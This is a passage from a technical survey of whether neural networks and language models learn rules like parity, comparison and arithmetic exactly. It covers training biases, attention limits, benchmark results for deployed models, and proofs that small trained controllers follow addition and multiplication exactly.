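If the first two voters vote −1, the second formula gives −1 + 2x₃. This is 1 if the third voter votes 1, so the third voter overrules the other two. The output has the correct sign for the other seven combinations of votes.

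Abbe and colleagues prove their results for a random-features model, in which only the last layer is trained, and for two types of linear network, which can represent only linear functions. The evidence for transformers is experimental. Very large learning rates and some other architectures weaken the preference, and it can fade when the rule depends on many digits.

This preference may also explain some failures on longer inputs. If the training numbers have at most 20 digits and the remaining positions always hold the same symbol, those positions are like the switch that is always up. *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (2024) proves that the minimum-degree interpolator ignores every such position, so it is wrong whenever the rule depends on one of them. The proof takes any function that fits the training data and replaces the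 unused digits with their constant value. The new function still fits, and it has a lower degree profile if the original depended on those digits. A network that applies the same weights at every position may avoid the problem, because what it learns about early digits also applies to later ones.

A designer who knows something about the rule can counteract the preference. Abbe and colleagues made a preliminary attempt with a penalty based on symmetry. In the light example, swapping the switches does not change the rule, so a penalty on functions that change under the swap would favor x₁·x₂ over x₁.

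The preference for low degree doesn't explain why a learner would choose "strictly larger" over "at least as large". Swapping a and b and flipping the output turns one rule into the other without changing the length of any product. The earlier bound for symmetric learners relies on this same symmetry.

### Why gradient descent struggles with parity

Gaussian elimination can almost always identify a parity rule on 100 binary digits from 110 random examples. Gradient descent has much more difficulty because it relies on averages, and almost any average looks the same whichever parity rule produced the labels.

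Michael Kearns introduced the *statistical query* model in 1993. In this model, the learner requests the average value of some function of the input and label, and receives an answer that may be off by a small tolerance τ. It never receives individual examples. Kearns proved that no efficient learner of this kind can learn parity rules.

The gradient of an expected loss is an average of this kind. Let h(x) be the network's output, y the correct label (±1), and w one of the weights. For the squared loss ½(h(x) − y)², the gradient is

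$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[h(x)\,\frac{\partial h}{\partial w}\right]-\mathbb{E}\!\left[y\,\frac{\partial h}{\partial w}\right]$$

Only the second term depends on the rule, and it measures how strongly ∂h/∂w correlates with the labels. Any two different parity rules agree on exactly half of all inputs, so they are uncorrelated with each other, and no function can be strongly correlated with many of them. If ∂h/∂w always lies between −1 and 1, the squares of its correlations with all 2^n parity rules add up to at most 1.

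For n = 100, the typical correlation is therefore at most 2^−50, or about 10^−15. Estimating it from a batch of B examples gives an error of around 1/√B, so detecting it would take about 10^30 examples. With fewer, the training step and the resulting weights are nearly the same whatever the rule is.

The argument has several limits:

- With 20 digits, the typical correlation is about 1/1,000, which large batches can detect.
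- Written intermediate steps make the task easy. If the network writes down the parity of the digits so far, each new step depends on only two values.
- Gradient descent on single examples can escape the argument in principle. Theorists have designed networks in which such updates carry out any efficient learning algorithm, including elimination, but nobody would design a practical network this way.

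A network that fails to learn a parity rule is right about half the time, so its failure is obvious in any test. The failure is harder to notice if parity is a small part of a larger rule. If the output depends on a parity check in 1% of cases, a network that learns everything else is right about 99.5% of the time.

### Sensitive rules and attention that spreads out

A rule's *sensitivity* on an input is the number of digits that would each change the output if flipped alone. Parity on 64 digits has a sensitivity of 64 on every input. Comparing two 32-bit numbers has an average sensitivity of just under 2, because a digit can matter only if all the higher digits of the two numbers agree.

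Transformers struggle with highly sensitive functions because attention takes weighted averages. If attention weighs 1,000 binary digits equally, flipping one digit changes the average by 0.001. To compute parity from this average, the later layers must give one output at 0.500, the opposite at 0.501, and the first again at 0.502. Some weights achieve this, but slightly different weights compute a different function. Hahn and Rofin, in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024), prove that transformers computing highly sensitive functions occupy isolated points in the space of possible weights. This helps explain why training tends to find less sensitive functions. But low sensitivity, like low degree, cannot explain errors on equal pairs, because the two comparisons have the same average sensitivity.

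Even when a rule depends on only one position, attention can have difficulty singling it out in a long input. A transformer gives each of n positions a score sᵢ and converts the scores into weights with the *softmax* function. If the scores differ by at most R, then

$$\alpha_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{s_j}}\ \le\ \frac{e^{R}}{n}$$

because every term in the sum is at least e^(sᵢ − R). With a fixed R, every weight shrinks toward zero as the input gets longer. Suppose the relevant position has a score 10 higher than all the others, which have equal scores. It gets 99.6% of the weight among 100 positions, about half among 22,000, and about 2% among a million.

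Veličković and colleagues prove in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) that attention spreads out this way, and they attribute the effect to softmax. They note that attention always looks sharp on inputs like those used in training, which may mislead people about how the network handles longer ones. Even finding the smallest item in a list, which is easy in principle, becomes unreliable on larger inputs.

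The proof shows that attention spreads out, but not that this causes any particular error. In the flip-flop experiments, penalizing spread-out attention reduced errors, which is consistent with it being a cause. But errors also occurred on sequences that were no longer than the training sequences, so length cannot be the whole cause.

Later work has looked at alternatives to standard attention. Differential attention subtracts one set of attention weights from another, which its designers argued would cancel out noise. *SEMA* (2025) finds that differential attention also spreads out, and cites evidence that linear attention, which needs less computation, spreads out much faster than softmax. Another option is to multiply all scores by log n. In the example above, the relevant position would then keep nearly all the weight at any length, provided the network still gave it the highest score.

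### Networks that find the rule late

Some networks do reach the exact rule, long after they have fitted their training data. Power and colleagues described this effect in 2022 and called it *grokking*. They trained small networks on part of the table for an operation such as addition modulo 97, which works like adding hours on a 97-hour clock. The networks soon got every training example right but still failed on the rest of the table. After much more training, their accuracy on the rest rose sharply.

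Nanda and colleagues (2023) worked out how a one-layer transformer adds modulo 113 after grokking. The network represents numbers as angles on a circle and, in effect, gives each possible answer c the score

$$\sum_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

where k runs over a few frequencies. Every cosine equals 1 if c is the correct answer. Because 113 is prime, every cosine is below 1 for any other c, so the correct answer always has the highest score. With a single frequency, the runner-up scores 0.998, and rounding or small errors in the weights could reverse the order. Additional frequencies widen the gap. There are only 12,769 pairs of numbers, so a tester can check the network on all of them.

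The network trained on 30% of these pairs, which do not determine the other answers. It got those right because training favored a function that matched the rule, just as it favors the wrong function when a switch is always up. Training also seems to favor the right function in small controllers for arithmetic. A penalty on large weights encourages grokking, perhaps because the circular method needs smaller weights than memorizing the table. This explanation fits the experiments, but there is no general theorem for when the preferred function will be the rule.

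Grokking also occurs in larger networks trained on made-up facts. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes experiments on two tasks. One requires combining two facts, such as who someone's wife is and when she was born, and the other requires comparing two people's ages. The networks fitted their training data after 14,000 steps but took about 50 times as many to generalize with near-perfect accuracy. Even then, they could not combine two facts if both had appeared only on their own in training, although they could compare ages in such cases.

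## Tests of deployed language models on elementary rules

A wrong answer from a deployed language model shows only that the model does not follow the rule on every input under the conditions of that test. A model that gets a multiplication problem wrong when it must answer immediately may get it right if it can write out its reasoning or run a short program, or if the question is reworded.

### Multiplication and addition

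In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested five small open models on 16,991 multiplication problems. Each model had to complete a prompt such as "34 × 29 =" within ten tokens, so it could not write out its working or use a tool. The problems covered all products of one- and two-digit numbers, plus random samples of larger ones. The most accurate model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, got 60.8% right, and the least accurate, Llama-3.2-3B, got 25.0%. Qwen3.5-2B scored 56.4% overall but only 26.5% when both numbers had three digits.

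Qwen3.5-2B got more than four in ten products wrong, but its wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average. It would therefore score well on a loss that measured relative error.

Of its 3,542 wrong tens digits, 92.7% differed from the correct digit by an even number, compared with about 44% for random guesses. If the correct product was 986, for example, the model was more likely to answer 966 than 976. Bolton and colleagues suggest that the model represents whether a digit is even or odd more reliably than it represents the digit itself. That would fit a representation of numbers as angles, like the one Nanda and colleagues found in their grokked network. Bolton and colleagues have not yet examined the model's internal representations to check this. The Llama and Gemma models did not show the same pattern of errors.

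Much larger models make mistakes even in addition. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 100 random sums at every length from 1 to 100 digits and asked for only the answer. For all models that could not run code, accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers got longer, and most already made a noticeable share of mistakes at 20 digits. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better when it could run code, but it sometimes did not run it or copied the result incorrectly.

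Two kinds of mistake account for 62.9% of GPT-5's wrong answers, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's:

- *Misalignment*: the model adds the numbers as if one of them were shifted by a few places. GPT-5, which mostly made this mistake, was more accurate when the length was a multiple of three. It reads digits in groups of three, and any other length leaves a shorter group at the end.
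- *Close carries*: the model carries a 1 when the digits in a column add up to 9, or fails to carry when they add up to 10. It might answer 89 for 45 + 34, or 70 for 46 + 34.

About one column in five has a digit sum of 9 or 10, so a sum of two 75-digit numbers has about 15 such columns. If a model gets each of them wrong with probability p, independently of the others, it gets all 15 right with probability (1 − p)^15, which is 86% for p = 1%. Bie and colleagues compared this formula with the positions at which the models made their first carrying mistake. It often fitted well, especially for Gemma 3 27B, although several models made fewer mistakes than predicted in the last of these columns. This suggests that the models usually carry correctly and occasionally make a mistake, whereas the strict comparison is wrong on every equal pair.

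### Zero-error horizons

A model's accuracy depends on which problems the tester includes. A model that is nearly perfect on products up to 20 × 20 may do much worse on products up to 99 × 99. Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, instead measures the *zero-error horizon*, the largest size up to which a model solves every problem. If T_n is the set of all problems up to size n, and C is the set of problems the model gets right, then

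$$\text{ZEH}=\max\{\,n : T_n\subseteq C\,\}$$

This applies the standard of exact learning to a finite part of the rule's domain.

Sato measured the horizon of the December 2025 version of GPT-5.2 on four tasks. The model had no tools and had to reply with only the answer.

| Task | Measure of size | Horizon | A problem it got wrong | Correct answer | GPT-5.2's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | The larger number | 126 | 127 × 82 | 10,414 | 10,314 |
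| Is the number of 1s odd or even? | Digits | 4 | 11000 | Even | Odd |
| Are the brackets balanced? | Characters | 10 | An 11-character string | No | Yes |
| Fewest colors so that linked points differ | Points | 4 | Five points with four links | 2 | 3 |

No string of 11 brackets can be balanced, because each opening bracket needs a closing one and 11 is odd.

A random test could easily have missed the multiplication mistake. GPT-5.2 correctly computed all 15,876 products of numbers up to 126. If 127 × 82 were its only error among products of numbers up to 127, a test of 1,000 random products from that range would miss it about 94% of the time.

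The parity result is weaker evidence of what the model can do when it can write down intermediate steps, because those steps make parity much easier. But in January 2026 Sato also tried the bracket problem in the web interface with GPT-5.2-Thinking, which generates reasoning before it answers. This model also often classified the brackets as balanced, though Sato does not give the number of attempts.

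The horizon also depends on the wording of the question. Sato asked Qwen2.5-14B for products in five ways and measured horizons between 26 and 43. So GPT-5.2's horizon of 126 does not guarantee that it will get 57 × 38 right in an email about an invoice. If the rule is supposed to hold in every context, the well-formed inputs include all such emails, and nobody can test them all.

Two models with the same average can have different horizons. Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B both correctly answered 98.6% of the 9,801 products up to 99 × 99, but their horizons were 33 and 42, respectively. If the 72B model's mistakes were scattered at random, its chance of getting all 1,764 products up to 42 × 42 right would be less than one in ten billion, so its mistakes must be concentrated among larger numbers.

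Sato interprets this as a sign that larger models rely less on memorized products and more on something like long multiplication. Their mistakes fit this interpretation. Answers that were off by a multiple of ten up to 100, as if the model had made a carrying mistake, made up 58% of wrong answers in the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 90% in the largest.

Measuring a horizon soon becomes impractical as models improve. There are about 2.2 trillion binary strings of up to 40 digits, so a tester could not check a parity horizon of 40 by asking about each one. Even a very long horizon does not show whether the model fails at the next size.

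### Running the same problem several times

Language models usually choose each token at random, with the probabilities that the network assigns. The same question can therefore get a correct answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. Testers summarize repeated runs in two opposite ways. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all of them do. If each run succeeds independently with probability p, then

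$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k,\qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k$$

With p = 0.9 and eight runs, pass@8 is more than 99.99999%, while pass^8 is 43%.

Pass^k can also distinguish between models with the same average. Suppose one model has a 90% chance of solving each of 100 problems, while another always solves 90 of them and never solves the other ten. Both average 90% accuracy, but pass^8 is 43% for the first model and 90% for the second, and the first model's score falls toward zero as k increases. A company that wants to give every customer the same correct answer about a refund should prefer the second model, provided it knows which questions not to give it.

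An exact model would have a pass^k of 100% for every k, but so would a model that used the strict comparison, if no problem in the test set had an equal pair.

### How mistakes add up over long tasks

Many tasks require a model to get a long series of steps right. If it gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes t steps without a mistake with probability p^t. At 99.9% per step, that leaves about 37% over 1,000 steps. Solving for the number of steps that the model completes with probability s gives

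$$H_s=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

| Accuracy per step | 50% chance of no mistakes | 80% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | about 69 steps | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 690 | 220 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,900 | 2,200 | 100 |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this formula to argue that small gains in accuracy per step can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can complete. Raising accuracy from 99.9% to 99.99% would barely change the score on a test of single steps, but it makes those tasks ten times as long.

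The research organization METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. Its best-known figure is the 50% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. The 80% horizon is shorter. If a model had a constant chance, per minute of human work, of making a mistake that causes it to fail the task, its 80% horizon would be 32% of its 50% horizon. A model with a 50% horizon of ten hours would then have an 80% horizon of about 3 hours and 13 minutes and a 99% horizon of less than nine minutes.

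The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is wider if some tasks carry a higher risk per minute than others of the same length. The model starts to fail the riskier tasks at short lengths, which lowers the 80% horizon, while the safer tasks keep its overall success rate above 50% at longer lengths. Neither horizon identifies a length at which the model never fails.

Sinha and colleagues tested whether mistakes are independent. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. In every turn, the model received a word from the list, looked up its number, and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. The models came from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, had 4 to 32 billion parameters, and had to answer without writing out their reasoning. Over 100 trials each, most models were almost perfect on the first turn,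 but even the best, Qwen3-32B, got through turn 15 without a mistake in fewer than half of its trials.

At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, it would have taken about 69 turns to fall that far. When the model had made no earlier mistakes, its actual accuracy must have averaged below 96% per turn. The first turn was unusually easy, since the model only had to add a number to zero.

Sinha and colleagues then edited the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong. The model's accuracy at turn 100 fell as that share rose, an effect they call *self-conditioning*. Very large models showed it too, even though they were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show it, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

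So mistakes are not independent, at least in models that answer directly. But self-conditioning doesn't affect success on a task that requires every step to be right, because the first mistake fails the run before it can cause others. It matters more in tasks where a model can still recover.

Reasoning also let models do far more additions in a single turn. Even DeepSeek-V3, which has 670 billion parameters, failed at more than six additions without it. With reasoning, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If GPT-5's mistakes were independent, it made about one mistake per 10,000 steps. This result may not carry over to tasks in which each step depends on the previous one, because a sum can be split into independent parts.

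Language models can complete much longer runs without mistakes if the task is split into steps. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved a puzzle of over a million moves by giving each move to separate agents and taking votes on the answers. Without voting, a model would need an error rate below one in 1.5 million per move to have an even chance of solving the puzzle without a mistake.

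### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

That puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, which researchers at Apple had made a popular test of reasoning models in June 2025. The player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg along the way. Only one disk may move at a time, and a larger disk may never lie on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves, and a simple procedure generates every move.

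In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave Tower of Hanoi and three other kinds of puzzle to models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Claude and DeepSeek could write up to 64,000 tokens, including their reasoning. No model could use tools. The researchers analyzed 25 attempts per model at each puzzle size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly all Tower of Hanoi puzzles with five disks, which take 31 moves. The models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks and fell to almost zero with more. Near the collapse, the models also started to write less reasoning, even though they had plenty of tokens left. Including the procedure in the prompt did not help.

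Lawsen (2025) objected in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the test confused the ability to reason with the ability to write out a long answer. Listing the moves takes about ten tokens each, so 64,000 tokens are enough for only 12 or 13 disks. Some models stopped early, and their output said that this was to keep the answer from getting too long. But Lawsen conceded that most models failed well before they reached the limit. Eight disks take 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens.

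In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks. They also pointed out that with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40, which an early stop cannot explain. Others repeated the test in ways that made the length of the answer less of a problem:

- *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) used at most eight disks and a limit of 30,000 tokens. No answer ran into the limit, so it was not the main cause of failure.
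- Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, with ten trials per setting. It still had difficulty at around eight disks. Two copies of the model that took turns did worse and often moved disks back and forth without making progress.

A constant error rate per move does not explain the collapse either. If a model makes its first mistake after about 40 moves on average, its error rate is about 2.5% per move. At that rate, it should solve only 46% of puzzles with five disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly all of them, so moves must become harder to get right as the number of disks grows.

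Lawsen's other main objection was to the River Crossing puzzle, in which pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. Shojaee and colleagues had counted models as failing puzzles with six or more pairs and a three-person boat, which have no solution. They removed these cases from the revised version, but said that most models already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 crossings.

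Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved River Crossing with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four. This takes almost 200 crossings but little thought, because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others across one pair at a time. With a boat that holds three, this method does not work, and the model often failed with only four or five pairs. The number of steps is therefore a poor measure of a puzzle's difficulty.

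Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the moves for 15 disks. Most of the programs were correct, although there were too few trials for firm conclusions. A correct program of this kind works for any number of disks, so a model may be able to write an exact procedure that it cannot reliably carry out. Shojaee and colleagues do not accept programs as a substitute because they wanted to know whether models can carry out the steps themselves, but a program is enough for a user who only needs the right moves.

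### Older failures and newer models

György and colleagues based much of their case against current training methods on failures of earlier models. *Alice in Wonderland*, by Nezhurina and colleagues, used short problems about family relations. For example, if a girl has three brothers and two sisters, each brother has three sisters, because the girl counts too. *Embers of Autoregression*, by McCoy and colleagues, covered tasks such as counting, swapping articles in a sentence, and decoding messages in which every letter is shifted by a fixed number of places. *GSM-Symbolic*, by Mirzadeh and colleagues, varied the details of school math problems. In Xie and colleagues' 2024 study of travel planning, GPT-4 succeeded only 0.6% of the time.

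These results come from earlier models and may not apply to current ones. György and colleagues acknowledge that newer models often solve the problems that earlier ones failed, but they doubt that the improvements are fundamental, because people keep finding new failures of the same kind.

Published failures are weaker evidence of unreliability than they seem, because researchers report surprising mistakes and rarely report the many easy questions that a model gets right. New failures can also keep appearing as models become much more reliable, since testers can search harder or try stranger inputs. Sato's method is designed to find the smallest problem that a model gets wrong, which is usually also the most embarrassing one. Such a failure shows that the model is not exact, but it doesn't show how often users will encounter mistakes. Random tests like those of Bie and colleagues estimate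 the error rate, but only for the distribution they sample from, which includes problems that few users ask, such as adding 75-digit numbers.

Errors on easy inputs also don't show that these models cannot reason. Bolton and colleagues note that language models have recently helped to settle open questions in mathematics, including some of Paul Erdős's conjectures. OpenAI announced a proof on the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. A mathematician can have a model attempt a proof a hundred times and keep one that passes checking, so the relevant measure is closer to pass@k. A payroll department, however, needs the right amount for every employee every month, and a model that is usually right will still underpay some of them.

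## Networks trained to follow a rule exactly

An error-free test cannot prove that a network follows a rule on every input, but researchers have proved that a few small networks, and programs extracted from them, do. They chose algorithms made of many small steps, trained networks to perform the steps, and ran the networks repeatedly until they reached an answer. Each step depends on only a few symbols, so the proofs need to cover far fewer cases than there are inputs.

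### Averaging an ensemble

In *Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks* (2025), Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and Fountoulakis proved that a large enough *ensemble* of very wide networks can learn to add and multiply binary numbers of a fixed length. An ensemble is a group of separately trained networks whose outputs are averaged.

A simpler task from the same paper illustrates the mechanism. The ensemble has to put k binary digits into a fixed new order. If the rule reverses four digits, the training set contains only the four inputs with a single 1, pairing 1000 with 0001, 0100 with 0010, and so on. There are 15 inputs with at least one 1, and the ensemble has to get the other 11 right without having seen them. In general, it learns from k of the 2^k − 1 such inputs. For 32 digits, that is 32 examples out of about 4.3 billion.

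Each network has one hidden layer, which the proof assumes to be infinitely wide. In this limit, training changes each weight so little that the output depends on the changes linearly. The theory of the *neural tangent kernel* then gives an explicit formula for what training produces. Averaged over all random starting weights, the output for an input x is

$$\mu(x)=\sum_j w_j(x)\,y_j$$

where y_j is the correct output for training example j. The coefficient w_j(x) is positive if x has a 1 in the same place as example j, and zero or slightly negative otherwise. Each output digit is 1 in exactly one training example, so its average is positive precisely when the digit should be 1.

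If the network has no bias terms and uses the common kind of hidden unit, which outputs max(0, s) for a weighted sum s, the formula gives averages of about −0.04, 0.41, 0.41 and 0.41 for the input 1110. Replacing positive numbers with 1 and all others with 0 gives the correct output, 0111.

A single network can still get this wrong, because its outputs vary around these averages with its starting weights, and −0.04 is close to zero. Averaging N networks reduces the variation. If a digit's output has mean μ and variance σ², the average of N networks is off by |μ|/2 or more with probability at most

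$$2\,e^{-N\mu^2/(8\sigma^2)}$$

For k digits, σ²/μ² grows at most in proportion to k. To cover all inputs at once, the probability of an error on each digit of each input must be below about 1 in k · 2^k, so the required exponent is also proportional to k. Multiplying the two gives an ensemble size on the order of k².

The remaining chance of failure comes from the random starting weights. An ensemble that succeeds is right on every input, whereas a successful PAC learner may still be wrong on a fraction ε of them.

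### Addition as a set of templates

Addition takes several steps, and each must be simple enough for the same argument to work. Back de Luca and colleagues describe a step with *templates*. A template specifies what a small block of digits might contain and which output digits should be 1 if the block matches.

One way to do this for addition is to treat the two digits in each column as a block. If exactly one of them is 1, the new top number gets a 1 in that column. If both are 1, the new bottom number gets a 1 in the next column to the left, as a carry. Repeating this step until the bottom number is zero leaves the sum on top. Starting from 011 and 001 (3 + 1), it gives 010 and 010, then 000 and 100, and finally 100 and 000, so the answer is 100, or 4.

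A fixed encoding turns the possible contents of each block into vectors at right angles to one another. Every input is then a combination of training examples, one from each block, just as 1110 combines 1000, 0100 and 0010. Several templates can set the same output digit to 1, which adds a difficulty. Suppose a digit should be 1, and c templates that do not match the input also set it to 1. The digit's average is then w¹ + c·w⁰, where w¹ is the positive coefficient and w⁰ the negative one. This is still positive as long as c is smaller than −w¹/w⁰. For addition, Back de Luca and colleagues show that this ratio is at least 4, while c is at most 2.

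Rounding after every step restores exact 0s and 1s, so small deviations cannot build up. For two numbers with ℓ binary digits each, the method needs 4ℓ training examples and 2ℓ steps for addition, and 21ℓ examples and 4ℓ² + 3ℓ steps for multiplication. For 32-digit numbers, this means 128 examples for addition and 672 for multiplication, although there are 2^64 possible pairs. The number of examples grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of possible inputs.

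The same method works for an instruction called "subtract and branch if negative". A computer with only this instruction can run any program that fits in its memory, so the result is not limited to arithmetic.

The theorem applies to infinitely wide networks trained on every template. Back de Luca and colleagues trained actual networks only for the reordering task. For addition and multiplication, they evaluated the infinite-width formula on various random inputs. The length of the numbers is also fixed in advance, so longer numbers require training a new ensemble.

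*Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* (Fetrat Qharabagh, Back de Luca and colleagues, 2026) partly relaxes this last restriction. Its algorithms run on a network of linked points, such as towns connected by roads. The ensemble learns what a single point should do with its own data and the messages from its neighbors. Every point uses the same ensemble, so adding a town does not require learning a separate set of rules for it.

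Each point writes its messages in a slot that no other point within two links uses, so messages don't overwrite each other. If no point has more than D neighbors, at most D² other points are within two links of it, so D² + 1 slots are enough. A road map on which no town has more than four neighbors needs at most 17 slots, however many towns it has. Fetrat Qharabagh and colleagues prove that the ensemble can exactly carry out standard algorithms for searching a graph and finding shortest paths, again with high probability and in the infinite-width limit. The ensemble's memory for each point is finite, which limits the size of the graph for some algorithms.

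### Learning from visible actions

In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov and colleagues trained controllers that use an unbounded grid as memory, so they can work on inputs of any length. An expert program first solves some problems on the grid. As in Papazov and Flammarion's model, the learner observes what the expert reads and does at each step, but not the expert's internal state.

The controller's own memory is a short list of numbers, h. For every symbol x it has three matrices of learned weights, A[x], B[x] and C[x]. A step works as follows:

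1. The controller reads the symbol x in its current cell.
2. It computes B[x]h, which gives a score to each symbol it could write, and writes the one with the highest score.
3. It computes C[x]h, which gives a score to each possible movement, and makes the one with the highest score.
4. It replaces h with A[x]h.

Suppose the controller is carrying a 1 in a binary addition and reads another 1. Since 1 + 1 is 10 in binary, it should write 0, move left, and keep carrying. If it then reads 0, it should write 1 and stop carrying. The trace records the first step only as "read 1, wrote 0, moved left". The controller has to learn to represent the carry in h so that its later actions are correct.

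The controller for binary addition has 891 weights, and h contains 11 numbers. Papazov and colleagues trained it to predict the expert's next action in 25 traces, none with numbers longer than three digits. They then tested it on 5,000-digit numbers, using ten random pairs and the four pairs in which each number repeats a single digit. Every action had to match the expert's, which required 50,070,010 correct actions in a row when both numbers consisted entirely of 1s.

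They tried nine training schedules for each arithmetic task. The last column of the table shows how many runs passed both the random and the repeated-digit tests at the longest length.

| Task | Training traces | Longest training numbers | Test length | Runs that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 25 | 3 digits | 5,000 digits | 5 of 9 |
| Decimal addition | 250 | 3 digits | 5,000 digits | 5 of 9 |
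| Binary multiplication | 100 | 5 digits | 1,000 digits | 3 of 9 |
| Decimal multiplication | 10,000 | 5 digits | 1,000 digits | 2 of 9 |

All nine runs for binary addition passed the random tests, but four failed on repeated digits. The Neural GPU had a similar weakness. Longer training did not always help. In one run, the controller handled 5,000 random digits after 200,000 updates but only about 1,260 after 300,000. It passed both kinds of test after 400,000.

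Papazov and colleagues also trained a controller with 4,335 weights to act as a universal simulator, which runs any program written on the grid in a suitable code. The controller learned from 75 traces of five programs, on inputs of at most five symbols. It then ran those programs and five new ones correctly on all tested inputs of 500 symbols. In the longest test, copying a string, it performed more than 15 million correct actions.

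### Why no length is long enough to test

A learner that has studied every short trace can still have the wrong rule. For binary addition, Papazov and colleagues constructed a 14-state machine that performs exactly the same actions as the expert on all 196 pairs of numbers with at most three digits each, but stops too early on some longer numbers. For multiplication, they built a 38-state machine that matches the expert on all numbers of up to five digits and fails on longer ones.

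Some of the trained controllers were large enough to represent these faulty machines. Even so, five of the six larger controllers for each binary task passed every test at the longest length. Gradient descent seems more likely to find rules that keep working, at least with this design and these starting weights, but nobody has proved this. This may be because the faulty machines are more complicated, since the experts need only 11 and 32 states.

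Papazov and colleagues prove that no algorithm can calculate, for every pair of controllers, how long the test inputs must be before a clean result proves that the rule is right. The proof uses much the same pair of machines as Papazov and Flammarion's theorem about learning from traces. These machines behave differently only on inputs long enough for some program to finish. If an algorithm could compute a sufficient test length, running both machines on all inputs up to that length would reveal whether the program ever stops, which no algorithm can determine for every program.

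This result depends on the grid being unbounded. An algorithm can always determine whether two finite-state machines behave identically if they only read a string of symbols from beginning to end. The result doesn't rule out proving a particular controller correct, as Papazov and colleagues later did.

### Extracting a machine and proving it correct

A trained controller is difficult to analyze directly. Its 11 memory values are 32-bit numbers, so its memory could in principle be in up to 2^352 different states, or about 10^106. Papazov and colleagues therefore extracted a much smaller machine from it:

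1. They ran the controller on sample inputs and recorded the values of h.
2. They grouped values that were close together and treated each group as one state.
3. They checked whether the controller always performed the same action when it was in the same state and read the same symbol. If it did not, they halved the distance that counts as close and started again.
4. If the same state and symbol led to several different groups, they merged those groups.

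For binary addition, the researchers obtained a machine with 22 states from 100 sample runs. They obtained another, with 17 states, from a variant of the controller whose weights are probabilities. Extra training pushed these probabilities toward 0 and 1, and they then kept only the most likely action and next state in each case.

Both machines have more states than the 11-state expert, so their diagrams do not match the expert's. To prove that they behave identically to the expert, Papazov and colleagues divide its work into 27 phases, such as "propagate a carry" or "return to the marker", and list which states of the extracted machine can occur in each phase. For the 22-state machine, they use 50 checks to confirm that, for every phase and every symbol that can appear in it, the machine and the expert write the same symbol, move the same way and go on to matching phases.

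Both machines start in matching phases on identical grids. If they match before a step, they read the same symbol, and the checks ensure that they still match afterwards. By induction, they match after any number of steps.

This argument works only if the list of phases and symbols covers everything that can happen on a grid of any size. To prove that it does, Papazov and colleagues describe what the grid contains after each round. The expert adds one digit of the second number at a time. If the first number is A, and the digits of the second are b₀, b₁ and so on from right to left, then after k rounds the grid contains

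$$C_k = A+\sum_{j<k} b_j\,2^j$$

For 6 + 5, the second number is 101 in binary, so the values are 6, 7, 7 and 11. Another induction shows that each round turns C_k into C_{k+1}. The expert therefore ends with the correct sum, and so does the extracted machine.

Papazov and colleagues give eight such proofs, covering binary and decimal addition and multiplication, and the universal simulator. GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, generated the proofs, and the researchers checked them. A separate program confirms the finite checks, such as the 50 for binary addition, but the arguments about unlimited lengths rely on people to check them.

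### What the proof does not cover

The proofs are unconditional for the extracted machines, but for the neural controllers they depend on assumptions that Papazov and colleagues support with experiments rather than proof.

For machines made by grouping values of h, the assumption is that no further run of the controller would change the machine. In the addition experiment, the machine stopped changing after the first few of the 100 samples. In decimal multiplication, it was still changing after more than 1,800 of the 2,000 samples. A machine that has stopped changing over a set of samples might still change on a longer input.

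In the variant with probabilities, the assumption is that h always stays close to a list with a single 1 and otherwise 0s, which represents one definite state. Suppose that, with such a list, the right action always leads its closest competitor by a score of at least γ. If h differs from the list by a total of at most η, the lead shrinks by at most η. Rounding errors of up to ρ in each score can shrink it by another 2ρ. The controller therefore chooses the right action whenever

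$$\eta+2\rho<\gamma$$

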